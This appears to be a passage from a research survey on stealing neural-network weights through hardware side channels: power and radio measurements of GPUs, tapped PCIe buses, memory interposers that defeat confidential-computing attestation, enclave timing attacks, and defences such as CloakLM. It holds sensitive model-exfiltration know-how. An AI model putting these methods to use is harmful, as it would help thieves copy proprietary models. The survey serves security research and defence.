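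A second idea in *Kraken*, combining several measurements of the same weight from one trace, looks more promising. A trace contains several such measurements because a network uses each weight many times in one run, for example when an image filter slides across a picture. Horvath's team combined three of them and recovered one weight with only 10,000 traces. The number of measurements an attacker can combine depends on the position of the probe.

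They set three of every four inputs to zero here as well. This does not work on a language model because its first layer looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token. An attacker can therefore choose the tokens but not the numbers that go into the multiplication. *Kraken* concludes that an attacker would have to measure the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores instead, which Horvath's team has not yet done.

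Data-centre GPUs would be harder to measure too. The Jetson Orin Nano has eight processor blocks, while a data-centre GPU has more than a hundred and spreads a large model across them. Horvath and colleagues suggest using several probes in parallel and expect the cost to rise with the number of blocks. The attacker would also have to reach the chip under its cooling system, and *Kraken* warns that removing the heatsink from a large GPU could damage the GPU or make it shut down.

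### Why a network is harder to extract than a key

The *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken* experiments recovered weights only from the first layer or two. To study deeper layers, Qaiss and colleagues simulated noise-free traces that contain the exact number of bits set or changed at every addition, and ran the correlation attack on them from the first weight to the last. These traces are cleaner than any real attacker could get, so any difficulty that remains must come from the arithmetic of neural networks.

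| Target | Size | Noise-free traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES, a standard cipher | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 | Exact key |
| Small image classifier | 8 layers, about 550,000 weights | 5,000 | Same accuracy as the original |
| VGG-11 | 11 layers, about 9.7 million weights | 20,000 | Same accuracy as the original |
| ResNet-18 | 21 layers, about 11 million weights | 200,000 | Fails in the second-to-last layer |

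Even for the small classifier, 150,000 traces were not enough to recover all the exact weights. The cipher is much easier to attack because its designers made sure that a small change in the key scrambles the result, so a wrong guess at the key leads to wrong predictions almost everywhere. In a network, a slightly wrong guess at a weight gives a sum that is only slightly wrong, or even correct.

A wrong guess can give exactly the same sum as the true weight because floating-point numbers have limited precision. The 16-bit format in the simulation has ten bits for the digits after the leading 1, so the gaps between the numbers it can store grow with their size. Between 8 and 16, the gap is 1/128. Suppose the running total is 8, the next input is 0.5 and the weight is 0.1. The exact sum is 8.05, which the chip rounds to 8.046875. Any weight between about 0.086 and 0.102 gives the same result,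 and the format has about 256 different values in that range. The attacker cannot tell them apart from this trace. A different input shifts the range and rules out some of these values, so the attacker needs many traces with varied inputs.

Adjacent weight values become harder to tell apart as the sum grows. Qaiss and colleagues measured how often a weight and the next value in the number format lead to exactly the same partial sum. This happened with about half of the inputs for the second weight in a sum, and with almost all of them for weights near the end of a long sum. The longest sums had 1,152 weights in the small classifier and 4,608 in VGG-11. Predicting the number of changed bits worked better than predicting the number of set bits, because it produced fewer ties.

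Rounding may be a smaller obstacle in language models than this suggests. *Kraken* describes an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer GPU, running the small language model Llama 3.2 1B by multiplying 16-bit numbers but keeping the running total in 32 bits. In 32 bits, neighbouring numbers just above 8 are about a millionth apart, which is close enough to separate all 256 values in the example. Integer formats, such as the Jetson's 8-bit weights, do not round their partial sums. Qaiss and colleagues used 16-bit sums throughout and left integer arithmetic for future work.

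The other cause is falling data variability, which a more precise number format would not fix. The attack yields information about a weight only when that weight's input changes from trace to trace. But a classifier discards differences between its inputs, since it has to give the same answer for thousands of different photographs of cats. Many networks also set all negative values to zero between layers. Deep in the network, an input may therefore take only a few different values. If it is always zero, the weight never affects the sum and cannot be recovered, however many traces are collected.

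Qaiss and colleagues found two ways to reduce this problem. First, they fed the network real photographs instead of the random pixels used in earlier attacks, because real images keep the deeper layers more active. Second, because an image filter applies the same weights at many positions in a picture, they attacked each weight at the position where the input varies most. Without this, the attack on VGG-11 failed even with 40,000 traces.

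Deeper layers still needed more traces. In VGG-11, the second layer needed about 500, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces grows exponentially with depth, and that the method is unlikely to scale to models like GPT-3, which has 96 layers. If the number doubled with each layer, a 96-layer model would be out of reach however good the measurements were. They base their conclusion on three image classifiers and did not simulate a language model, so the growth rate for a language model is unknown.

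BarraCUDA's target network had random weights, which Qaiss and colleagues show are a poor stand-in for trained ones. When they drew weights at random between −5 and 5, the values passing through the network grew until they overflowed the 16-bit format from the fourth layer on. With the random weights normally used to start training, these values shrank towards zero. In both cases the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer on, but it got much further on the trained network.

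### Why an approximate copy is much cheaper

With 5,000 noise-free traces, the copy of the small classifier matched the original's 84.45 per cent accuracy, although many of its weights were slightly wrong. More traces did not improve the accuracy. The copy is still accurate because the two obstacles mostly hide details that have little effect on the classifier's answers.

If rounding prevents an attacker from telling two weights apart, it usually also prevents the difference between them from affecting the output. Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight in a filter by the smallest possible step and followed the running total. Within a few more additions, the altered and original totals were identical more than 80 per cent of the time. Errors also disappear when the network replaces negative numbers with zero, because all negative numbers then give the same result. A weight whose input is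 always zero can have any value without affecting the output. For this reason, the attack got a large share of the weights wrong in one of VGG-11's last layers, yet the copy matched the original's accuracy of 92.78 per cent.

In their 2024 survey, Horváth and colleagues were more pessimistic about the effect of measurement errors. They simulated these errors in ResNet models of 18, 50 and 152 layers and found that the deeper models lost accuracy faster. But they modelled the errors as random noise on the weights, whereas Qaiss and colleagues used the errors that the attack actually makes, which tend to fall where rounding removes them.

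Wrong signs are more serious. If all the inputs to a neuron are zero or positive, reversing the sign of all its weights shifts almost every prediction by the same amount, or not at all, and a constant shift doesn't affect a correlation. The copy of the small classifier suddenly became worse at 6,000 and 7,000 traces because the attack had reversed the signs of one neuron's weights in the last layer, which made the copy consistently misclassify one type of image. An attacker with a few labelled images can spot this and reverse the signs again. A reversed neuron in an earlier layer can also be detected because it makes the next layer's correlations much lower.

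Adversarial inputs made with the 5,000-trace copy fooled the original network as often as inputs made with the true weights.

ResNet-18 was too deep even for an approximate copy. The run with 200,000 traces took about 2,400 GPU-hours, and Qaiss and colleagues put the cost at more than $5,000. An attacker can tell where the recovery fails because the best guess no longer stands out from the others. They can then keep the layers before that point and train the rest.

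### Adding realistic noise

Real measurements contain noise, which greatly increases the number of traces needed. Qaiss and colleagues added random noise to the simulated bit counts for the small classifier. With a standard deviation of 4 bits, an approximate copy needed about 200,000 traces, compared with 5,000 without noise. With 8 bits it needed about 400,000, and with 16 bits even 800,000 were not enough.

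The noise on a real GPU is far greater. To estimate it, Qaiss and colleagues recreated BarraCUDA's attack in their simulation and raised the noise until the results matched the published ones, which happened at a standard deviation of about 850 bits. The number of 1s in a random 16-bit number has a standard deviation of only 2, so the noise is more than 400 times as large as the signal. Averaging $N$ traces reduces noise by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so it would take roughly 180,000 traces just to make the noise as small as the signal, and many more to choose between tens of thousands of candidates.

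They then attacked a trained EfficientNet-B0 at this noise level, using real images and 12.24 million traces. The attack recovered 33.9 per cent of the weights in the first layer and 1.74 per cent in the second. The recreated BarraCUDA attack had recovered 85.76 and 76.39 per cent with the same noise and number of traces. The BarraCUDA setting was easier because the weights were random and each guess used the true values of the earlier weights, which a real attacker would not have.

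The figure of 850 is an estimate for one probe on one small GPU. It doesn't account for *Kraken*'s technique of combining several measurements from one trace, which would lower the effective noise. Qaiss and colleagues nevertheless doubt that better equipment and more traces will be enough, because the method fails on ResNet-18 even without noise.

A device's manufacturer can make the attack harder still. Horvath and colleagues suggest doing the multiplications in a random order, so that the attacker can't tell which weight is being used at a given moment, or mixing random numbers into the data. Both slow the model down. A simpler defense for 16-bit networks is to start the running total at the neuron's bias instead of at zero. The attacker then has to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of combinations from about 65,000 to 4.3 billion.

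### Measuring from across the room

All the attacks described so far put a probe on or next to the circuit board, but some of a GPU's emissions travel much further. A memory chip's clock emits a radio signal whose strength changes with how busy the memory is. *CLAIRVOYANCE* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) used this signal to work out a network's layer types and sizes from two metres away, through an office wall.

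Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented a more capable version, ModelSpy, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. Its receiver fits in a backpack. They trained a neural network to translate the signal into a list of layers, first on recordings of GPU memory activity, which they could collect automatically, and then on a smaller set of radio recordings. They tested it on 260 architectures it had not seen, running on five consumer GPUs.

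On average, ModelSpy correctly identified the layer type at 97.6 per cent of the moments in a recording and 94.0 per cent of the layer settings, such as filter sizes. In a distance test with one of the GPUs, accuracy on layer types was 86.7 per cent at five metres but 42.3 per cent at seven. A concrete wall barely affected accuracy on layer types and lowered accuracy on settings from 88.4 to 85.7 per cent.

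These percentages overstate how complete the reconstructions are, because long layers span more moments than short ones. Xiao and colleagues also counted how many layers they would have to add, remove or change to correct each list. The average was about 14 per 100 layers, and the figure for ResNet-101 was about 20. The reconstructions were still useful to an attacker, because adversarial inputs made with a reconstructed architecture worked nearly as well as those made with the true one.

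ModelSpy does not recover weights, and its signal contains far too little information to recover them. After noise removal, an average recording has about 1,200 measurements (0.12 seconds at 10,000 per second), while the network has millions of weights. The signal also reflects how much data moves to and from memory, which depends on layer sizes and hardly at all on weight values.

Horvath's team tuned to the clock of the GPU's processor cores, instead of the memory signal, to look for weights at a distance. *Kraken* describes the core signal as much weaker but more likely to vary with the data. The team pointed an antenna at a desktop computer running Llama 3.2 1B on an RTX 4090. At 25 centimetres, and at 100 centimetres through a pane of glass, the signal changed measurably with the model's weights. They could also count the tokens the model generated, because each one produced its own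 burst.

*Kraken* then tried to recover single weights from 100 centimetres away. The attack assumed that the attacker already knew the other seven weights in the same sum, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth. With two million traces, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs, it ranked the correct value first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for a third. Some information about the weights therefore reaches an antenna a metre away, but the attack is far from extracting a model with about a billion weights, and *Kraken* describes it as not yet practical.

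*Kraken* points out that an attacker may not need to recover all of a model's weights. Many companies adapt an open model with LoRA, which leaves the published weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. An attacker can download the open model and recover only the additional weights, but this doesn't work against a company that built its model without using published weights and kept its own secret.

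### Why a data hall would be harder

ModelSpy and the long-distance test in *Kraken* both require someone to bring an antenna within a few metres of the GPU, so neither is a remote attack. Xiao and colleagues give the example of an attacker who poses as maintenance staff and walks along the corridor outside an AI company's office. In a large data centre, the target server may be much more than six metres from the corridor outside the server hall. Some machines have power sensors that software can read without an antenna, but Qaiss and colleagues doubt that these are precise enough to reveal weights.

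Inside a data-centre hall, other GPUs would probably be the attacker's main problem. Xiao and colleagues tested one computer at a time. When they placed a busy Wi-Fi router a metre from the target, accuracy on layer types fell from 97.1 to 88.4 per cent, although the router used a different channel. Hundreds of GPUs of the same model would emit the same kind of signal as the target on the same frequencies. If they were also running the same neural network, the antenna would pick up many copies of the same pattern, each at a different point in its run. ModelSpy's filters remove random noise and brief spikes, but they were not designed to separate the signals of identical GPUs.

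Large models are harder to attack this way because they run on several GPUs at once, each of which may handle different layers. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the GPUs' signals but have not tried it.

For an attack on weights, the neighbouring GPUs would act mainly as extra noise, since their work does not depend on the attacker's inputs. The number of traces needed grows roughly in proportion to the noise power. If 100 neighbours each added as much noise as the *Kraken* experiment had, the attacker would need about 200 million traces for each set of weights instead of two million. The attacker would also need to know what the target GPU was processing. In some of its leakage tests, Horvath's team filled every slot in the model's batch (the set of requests it processes together) with the same text, but a hosted service mixes requests from many customers.

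*Kraken* notes that metal shielding would also stop the leakage at a distance, and data-centre servers usually sit in metal cases inside metal racks. An attacker who opened the case would be close enough to touch the machine, and would then have faster ways to get the weights than measuring radio waves.

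## Reading weights from a tapped bus, and encrypted GPU computing as a defence

An attacker who can open an ordinary server can copy a model's weights by recording the PCIe link between the processor and the GPU. The weights cross this link unencrypted each time the service starts, so the attacker does not need to infer them from power draw or radio emissions. Confidential computing prevents this by encrypting the traffic. In 2025, however, researchers with cheap equipment defeated the check that lets a model's owner verify that a server is using confidential computing.

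### Rebuilding a model from PCIe traffic

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Hermes Attack*, recorded the PCIe traffic while a GPU classified a single image, and rebuilt the whole network from the recording. They were concerned with companies that sell a model inside a device, such as a surveillance system, for a licence fee of perhaps a million dollars a year. The seller can encrypt the disk and run the CPU's share of the work in an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the operating system cannot read. But the weights still have to cross the PCIe bus to the GPU, and the customer's staff can open the case and tap the bus.

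The team put a protocol analyser, an instrument for debugging PCIe hardware, between the motherboard and the graphics card. They attacked three consumer Nvidia cards, the GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti.

Most of what they recorded was useless to them. Besides the weights, the processor sends the GPU its input, the small programs it runs and many control signals. Classifying one handwritten digit on the GT 730 produced more than a million packets, of which about 20,000 were useful.

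The packets also arrived out of order. To fetch data from the processor's memory, the GPU sends a series of tagged requests. PCIe lets responses to different requests overtake each other, and a long response may come in several pieces. If the GPU asks for blocks A, B and C, the link might carry B, then the first half of A, then C, then the second half of A. Zhu and colleagues used the tags to match each piece to its request. They joined the pieces of each response, which always arrive in order, and sorted the resulting blocks by the order of the requests.

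Each type of layer uses its own GPU programs, which also cross the link, so an attacker can identify a layer's type even though the traffic doesn't label it. Before the attack, Zhu and colleagues ran known networks on the same cards and noted which programs went with which layers. They inferred that two layers were connected when a program for one read from memory where an earlier program for the other had written its results.

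To find the weights, they traced each program's input back to the transfer that delivered it. For the largest blocks, the transfer command did not include the size, so they calculated it from the layer's shape. For example, a convolutional layer with 3-by-3 filters, 64 input channels and 128 output channels has 3 × 3 × 64 × 128 = 73,728 weights.

| Network | Layers | Parameters | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy | Minutes to rebuild |
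|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 8 | 544,522 | 98.25% | 98.25% | 5 to 11 |
| VGG16 | 60 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 93.59% | 11 to 17 |
| ResNet-20 | 72 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 91.45% | 6 to 10 |

The accuracy figures come from 10,000 test images and were the same on all three cards. The copies lacked the dropout layers, which a network uses only during training, and listed some activation functions as separate layers, but neither difference affects the answers. By comparison, the electromagnetic attack on the Jetson Nano needed ten days of recordings to recover fewer than 10,000 weights.

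The analyser could store only four gigabytes of traffic in each direction, slightly too little for a larger VGG16 of about 500 megabytes, because PCIe and the GPU add so much data. At the same ratio, even the 64-gigabyte analyser that Zhu and colleagues suggest would fill up before a model with eight billion weights had finished loading. The ratio may be better for large models, since some control traffic does not grow with the weights. Zhu and colleagues also suggest recording a large model in sections over several runs. A model spread across eight GPUs would need eight taps, or one tap and eight restarts, because each GPU has its own connection. All of this takes money and time, but the difficulty does not grow exponentially with the network's depth, as it seems to for power measurements.

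### Why addresses are not enough

A tap can record both the data and the addresses it is written to or read from. Some attackers get only the addresses and learn much less.

Weizhe Hua, Zhiru Zhang and Edward Suh showed this in 2018 on a chip built for neural networks. When the chip starts to read numbers it has just written, a new layer has begun, and the amount it reads reveals the layer's size. Zhu and colleagues credit this attack with recovering the full architecture and part of the weights. Information about the weights leaked because the chip did not store zeros, which made the number of writes depend on the data, much as in the zero-skipping code described earlier.

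DeepSniffer (2020) is the conference version of the attack on edge devices that made adversarial inputs succeed 75.9 per cent of the time. Its attackers tapped a GPU's memory bus and PCIe link and predicted the sequence of layers from the pattern of events, but they recovered no weights. Zhu and colleagues also tapped a PCIe link, and they recovered every weight because they could read the packets' contents.

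Memory addresses can still reveal secrets in other kinds of program. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, tapped the memory bus of a server with Intel's SGX enclaves, which encrypted the data but not the addresses. They extracted confidential data from a spell checker and from Memcached, a program that stores and looks up records. A spell checker looks up each word at an address that depends on the word, so the addresses reveal the text. A model server reads the same weights in the same order whatever their values, so the addresses don't reveal those values.

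Encrypting the packets' contents is therefore enough to stop an attack like Hermes, even if the tap stays in place. Zhu and colleagues named encryption as the first possible defence, but ordinary GPUs at the time could not do it.

### Who can tap a cloud server

An outside customer of a cloud service cannot attach anything to the server, but the operator and its staff can. A company that rents its hardware has the fewest defences of its own against them, though they are not the only possible attackers. KU Leuven, whose researchers built one of the interposers described below, names data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as two routes to a server's motherboard.

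Some model companies run their products on hardware that the customer owns, the situation Zhu and colleagues described. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI, which use confidential computing to protect models on customers' premises, and the speech company Deepgram, which uses it to protect the weights of its voice models.

### Encrypting the path to the GPU

Confidential computing on a GPU starts with an AMD or Intel server processor, which creates a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor does not have. The model's owner runs the serving software inside this virtual machine.

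The processor also stops the GPU from reading that memory directly, so Nvidia's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, encrypts the data and places it in a bounce buffer. This is an area of ordinary memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can reach. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it on arrival. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on the keys when they start up. An attacker with a protocol analyser can still see how much data passes and when, but can't read the weights.

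Gu and colleagues explained that data must be unencrypted in GPU memory. Hardware firewalls around a protected region of that memory stop the processor and neighbouring GPUs from reading the data. *Confidential AI Solutions* describes Deepgram's weights as "encrypted throughout active inference", but this cannot be true of the copy in GPU memory.

Encryption protects the weights only if the server has it switched on, which the owner checks through attestation. The processor and the GPU each contain a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. On request, they sign a report of the chip's identity, its firmware and whether confidential mode is on. The owner checks the signatures and only then releases the key that decrypts the model file. This works only if attackers cannot sign such reports themselves.

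Estimates of the performance overhead differ. Jain and colleagues' figure of 10 to 20 per cent comes from studies published in 2024 and 2025, the earlier of which measured the H100. Nvidia has since tested its newer Blackwell GPUs with the language model Qwen 3.5 and reports "minimal performance overheads" across different numbers of users and lengths of prompt and answer. Nvidia has an interest in this result, but the design makes it plausible. According to Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential AI services, the bounce buffer causes most of the overhead, while calculations inside the GPU run at practically full speed. The weights pass through the buffer only once, and a text query takes up a few kilobytes. Programs that keep moving data between processor and GPU would slow down more.

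The protection also covers only the group of GPUs that supports it. According to Tinfoil, Nvidia encrypts NVLink only from Blackwell onwards. On H100 servers, a tap on NVLink would record the numbers that pass between GPUs, but usually not the weights. An attacker who could match enough of a layer's inputs with its outputs could in principle solve for the weights, as in the example $y = Wx$ at the start. Jain and colleagues add that the encryption does not cover the InfiniBand or Ethernet links between racks, and that one server without confidential mode is enough to leave a gap in the protection.

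Encryption does not hide contention for shared hardware either. *Behind Bars*, a 2026 conference paper by Gu, Levine and colleagues, presents a side-channel attack on the way Nvidia's MIG feature divides a GPU's cache among customers. Nvidia's documentation describes MIG as part of the foundation of its confidential computing, because it lets several protected customers share one GPU.

### Cheap taps on encrypted memory

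The virtual machine's memory is easier to reach than the inside of a GPU package. A memory module plugs into a socket, and an attacker can fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the two. Every signal between the processor and that module then passes through the attacker's board. In 2025, three groups of researchers, two of them with some members in common, used interposers to break confidential computing on server processors.

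| Attack | Cost of equipment | Processors affected | What the interposer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Third-generation Intel Xeon (SGX); AMD servers with SEV | Redirects memory accesses, so that the attacker can reach protected memory |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Third-generation Intel Xeon (SGX) | Records encrypted data on DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Fourth- and fifth-generation Intel Xeon and Xeon 6 (SGX and TDX); AMD Zen 5 (SEV-SNP) | Records encrypted data on DDR5 memory |

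The equipment was surprisingly cheap. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate from Lee and colleagues' work of about $170,000 for earlier equipment of this kind. They built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron, and read the signals with an outdated logic analyser. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports a similar price and method for WireTap.

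WireTap and TEE.fail exploit deterministic encryption without breaking the encryption itself. The same data at the same address always looks the same once encrypted. Chuang and colleagues trace this to a change Intel made when it raised the amount of memory SGX could protect from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

The weakness matters most for programs that handle a few known values repeatedly. A common method of signing messages fills a table with, say, 16 values that anyone can calculate, then picks one of them for every four bits of the secret key. An attacker records the encrypted form of each value as the program writes the table, then compares the program's later picks with this list. Each match reveals four bits, so 64 matches reveal a 256-bit key. Chuang and colleagues got an Intel attestation key by watching a single signing operation.

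This method is poorly suited to reading weights. The processor encrypts 16 bytes at a time, or eight two-byte weights, so the attacker would need a dictionary of every possible combination of eight weights. Intel describes WireTap as an attack on low-entropy data, meaning data with few possible values. Battering RAM does not have this restriction because, according to Intel, it gives the attacker arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory.

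A stolen attestation key is still a serious threat to weights. Chuang and colleagues took one from a machine that Intel's own check rated as fully trusted and up to date. With it they could sign reports for computers that had no protection. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run a notebook server and a chat interface for a language model without protection while passing Nvidia's check. Their attack does not read GPU memory, but stealing weights would not require that. If a model's owner releases its decryption key to any server that passes the check, a dishonest operator could obtain the key and copy the weights before they reach a GPU. Chuang and colleagues did not steal a model this way.

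Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected Xeon generations and repeats that Intel does not promise to prevent physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position on physical attacks and adds that AMD plans no mitigation. Intel says that an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeons and some Xeon 6 chips helps against Battering RAM, but it does not claim that the mode helps against the passive attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

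This leaves a gap in the product. Nvidia advertises protection "even from the host infrastructure provider", but it depends on processors whose makers leave physical security to that same provider. Chuang and colleagues and Intel both suggest checking where the chip is as well as what it is, so that an owner could release the weights only to particular processors known to be in a secure building. That would stop someone using a forged report and a computer elsewhere. It would stop the operator's own technicians only if the operator controls who can open its servers, and a customer who trusts the operator that far has less reason to pay for confidential computing.

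*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor, then exploited a flaw in the circuit that guards its permanently stored secrets. Milan is an older generation, but the result means that physical guards are not sufficient for every processor a cloud might use.

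### Models in processor enclaves

Some devices have a processor with an enclave but no confidential GPU. The simplest option on these devices is to run the whole model inside the enclave, which is slow but keeps the weights encrypted in memory.

*DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, NDSS, February 2026) describes an attack on this arrangement. The attacker controls the operating system, as a cloud provider might, and needs no physical access. The operating system cannot look inside the enclave, but it can interrupt it so often that the enclave advances about one instruction at a time. The attacker times each step. Different functions in a machine-learning library produce different sequences of timings, so the attacker can tell which functions ran and in what order, and from these deduce the layers.

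Architecture recovery was 97.3 per cent accurate for Darknet, 96.4 for TensorFlow Lite and 93.6 for ONNX Runtime, three libraries for running neural networks. The attacker has to know the library and its version. Park and colleagues recovered no weights, and their method faces the same obstacle as the cache attacks.

They list one attack on encrypted memory that comes closer. HyperTheft exploited the deterministic encryption of AMD's confidential virtual machines to train a functional copy of a model, but did not extract its weights. According to Park and colleagues, a microcode patch can stop the leak that HyperTheft relied on. AMD's newest processors also hide the encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but TEE.fail bypasses this protection with its interposer. Chuang and colleagues used TEE.fail to steal signing keys, but did not test it on a neural network.

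A faster arrangement splits the work between the enclave and an untrusted GPU. The GPU does the large multiplications on disguised weights and inputs, and the enclave keeps the secrets that undo the disguise. To save time, many designs precompute a fixed set of random patterns and mix them differently for each query. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, showed that reusing the patterns breaks this protection.

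A toy case shows the flaw. Suppose the enclave hides the numbers $(a, b)$ by adding a random multiple $c$ of the secret pattern $(1, 2)$, so that the GPU receives $(a + c,\; b + 2c)$. If an attacker submits the same input twice, the two disguised versions differ by a multiple of $(1, 2)$, which gives away the pattern. The attacker can then calculate

$$2(a + c) - (b + 2c) = 2a - b,$$

and the random number has vanished. Real systems use long lists of numbers and many patterns, but as long as the stock is fixed, enough queries will expose it.

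Saini and colleagues recovered one system's secret shuffling and, from it, the model's weights. Recovering one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with eight billion weights, took about six minutes, and they report that the attack scales to models with 405 billion weights. A related attack bypassed the checks that two other systems, Soter and TSQP, use to detect a GPU that returns false results. The attacker needs control of the machine with the GPU but no probe or interposer. This is one of the few published ways to obtain the exact weights of a large language model. It works only against this type of defence, which a confidential GPU makes unnecessary.

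### Scrambling the layout of GPU memory

Jain and colleagues published CloakLM in June 2026 as a defence for the many services that run without confidential computing. It adds about 300 lines of code to the common serving software vLLM and PyTorch. It aims to disrupt the orderly layout that allowed the researchers to rebuild models from a raw dump of GPU memory.

CloakLM loads the layers in a random order and scatters their contents across the GPU's memory in two-megabyte pieces. For Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, the share of the model stored in unbroken runs of memory fell from 91 per cent to 2 per cent. The GPU's page tables still record where each piece is, so the model gives the same answers. CloakLM also fills the PCIe link with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it.

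Eight hours was enough to rebuild 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model, but Jain and colleagues could not rebuild even 64 megabytes of a scrambled one in that time. They also imitated Hermes without a physical tap, by logging the transfers on their own machine and generating the packets that a tap would have captured. The copy of a small two-way classifier was about 90 per cent accurate without the defence and about 50 per cent accurate with it, which is no better than chance.

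They measured no slowdown in answering queries. Filling the link slowed loading by 9.1 seconds for a model with eight billion weights and 35.5 seconds for one with 30 billion. Scrambling took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. Repeating it every 1,000 to 1,500 rounds of inference had a negligible effect on speed, but more frequent scrambling slowed the service noticeably.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they aim to make theft harder, not impossible, and that they assume the serving machine's operating system, hypervisor, drivers and firmware are all trustworthy. The meaningless traffic is the weakest part of the defence. It increases the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to a little over eight minutes, which would be a minor delay for a thief when the weights stay in memory for days or weeks.

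Jain and colleagues also cite a source that does not support one of the threats CloakLM is meant to counter. They write that a computer with no part in serving the model can copy GPU memory at high speed over an idle PCIe link, citing Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023). That paper, *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, examines the caches that GPUs use to translate memory addresses, one of which was shared between MIG partitions. Two cooperating programs in different partitions could use it to exchange messages at up to 31 kilobits per second. Sending a 16-gigabyte model at that speed would take about 48 days, and the victim's partition would have to run the sending program. The shared cache also revealed which of six machine-learning frameworks another partition was using, but no weights.

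Zhang, Allen and colleagues copied all of a GPU's memory, but on their own machine and with a driver they had modified for research. Jain and colleagues used the same technique to obtain their dumps. Their test therefore represents an attacker who controls the driver on the GPU's host, which CloakLM's assumptions rule out.

In the memory dumps for their 2023 paper, Zhang, Allen and colleagues also found the page tables of every running program, and could use them to work out where each program's data lay. They studied two GPU generations, both older than the L40S cards on which Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM. If an L40S dump also contains the page tables, a thief with the complete dump could use them to undo CloakLM's scrambling, as could a program that can read all of GPU memory, as in GPUBreach. Jain and colleagues concede that CloakLM cannot stop an attacker who can read the page tables.

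## Power and timing signals that software can measure

The attacks that recovered weights from power draw relied on probes at or near the circuit board. Software can sometimes take cruder measurements without a probe. Many processors report their own energy use, and on some chips another user's circuit can sense how much current the victim's circuit draws. Some instructions also take longer on certain numbers, and a program can time the difference. At least two attacks based on such signals have recovered weights, but only from simple networks and under conditions that favoured the attacker.

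### A power sensor next to the victim

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip that customers can configure with their own circuits. Cloud providers rent out FPGAs for jobs such as genomics and video processing, and some companies run neural networks on them. If two customers shared one FPGA, each would get a separate region and could not read the other's data. Both regions would still draw current through the same supply wires, so the voltage would dip for one customer whenever the other's circuits were busy.

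An attacker can measure these dips with a time-to-digital converter, a sensor built from ordinary FPGA parts. It sends a clock pulse down a chain of tiny delay elements and counts how many the pulse passes in a fixed time. The elements slow down when the voltage falls, so the count drops. If the pulse normally passes 40 elements and now passes only 37, something else on the chip has drawn more current.

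Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues reported the first recovery of weights with such a sensor in *High-Fidelity Model Extraction Attacks via Remote Power Monitors* (2022). They attacked a binarized network, in which every weight is +1 or −1, so the circuit adds each input to a running total or subtracts it. They used correlation power analysis, predicting how many bits of the total would change. If the total is 8 and the next input is 4, a weight of +1 gives 12 and changes one bit (1000 to 1100), while −1 gives 4 and changes two (1000 to 0100).

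Dubey and colleagues found that the correct guess for the first three weights stood out after 25,000 traces from the sensor, compared with 400 from an oscilloscope on the board's power line. Those three weights have only eight possible combinations, and the researchers did not report copying a complete network. They also assumed that the attacker knew the inputs and the architecture.

The laboratory chip was unusually easy to read because it had 256 copies of the same multiply-and-add unit. The team added the copies because the signal from a single unit was too weak. A real accelerator also runs many units at once, but on different numbers, so the other units would add noise instead of strengthening the signal. If one unit gives 1/256 of the signal and the noise stays the same, the attack needs 256² times as many traces, or about 1.6 billion. Dubey and colleagues expected the attack to work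 with fewer copies and more traces, but did not test this.

In *MERCURY*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of sensor on a more realistic target, the Nvidia Deep Learning Accelerator, an open design that anyone can load onto an FPGA. Their attack recovers only the network's architecture. They generated 160 random networks with 2 to 16 layers, recorded the sensor's output while the networks ran, and trained another neural network to turn a recording into a list of layers. Once that network is trained, the attacker needs only one recording of the victim.

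On test recordings, errors in the lists amounted to 2 per cent of the layers when the networks processed handwritten digits and 16 per cent when they processed small colour photographs. The paper's headline error rate of 1 per cent applies to the training recordings. From the paper's description, the test recordings also seem to come from the same 160 networks as the training recordings, which would make the test easier than attacking an unfamiliar design.

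The sensor's position also affects the error, and in a cloud the provider might choose that position. In a separate test, moving the sensor raised the error from 14 per cent to between 25 and 51 per cent. Training on recordings from several positions reduced it to between 15 and 23 per cent. Yan, Lou and colleagues left the remote recovery of weights to future work. Their comparison of earlier attacks lists no remote attack that recovered weights, but it omits the 2022 result.

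More recent work has mostly tried to recover a network's inputs. In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) reconstructed full-size colour images from the first layer of an image classifier, using a generative model to fill in the colours. They did not recover weights.

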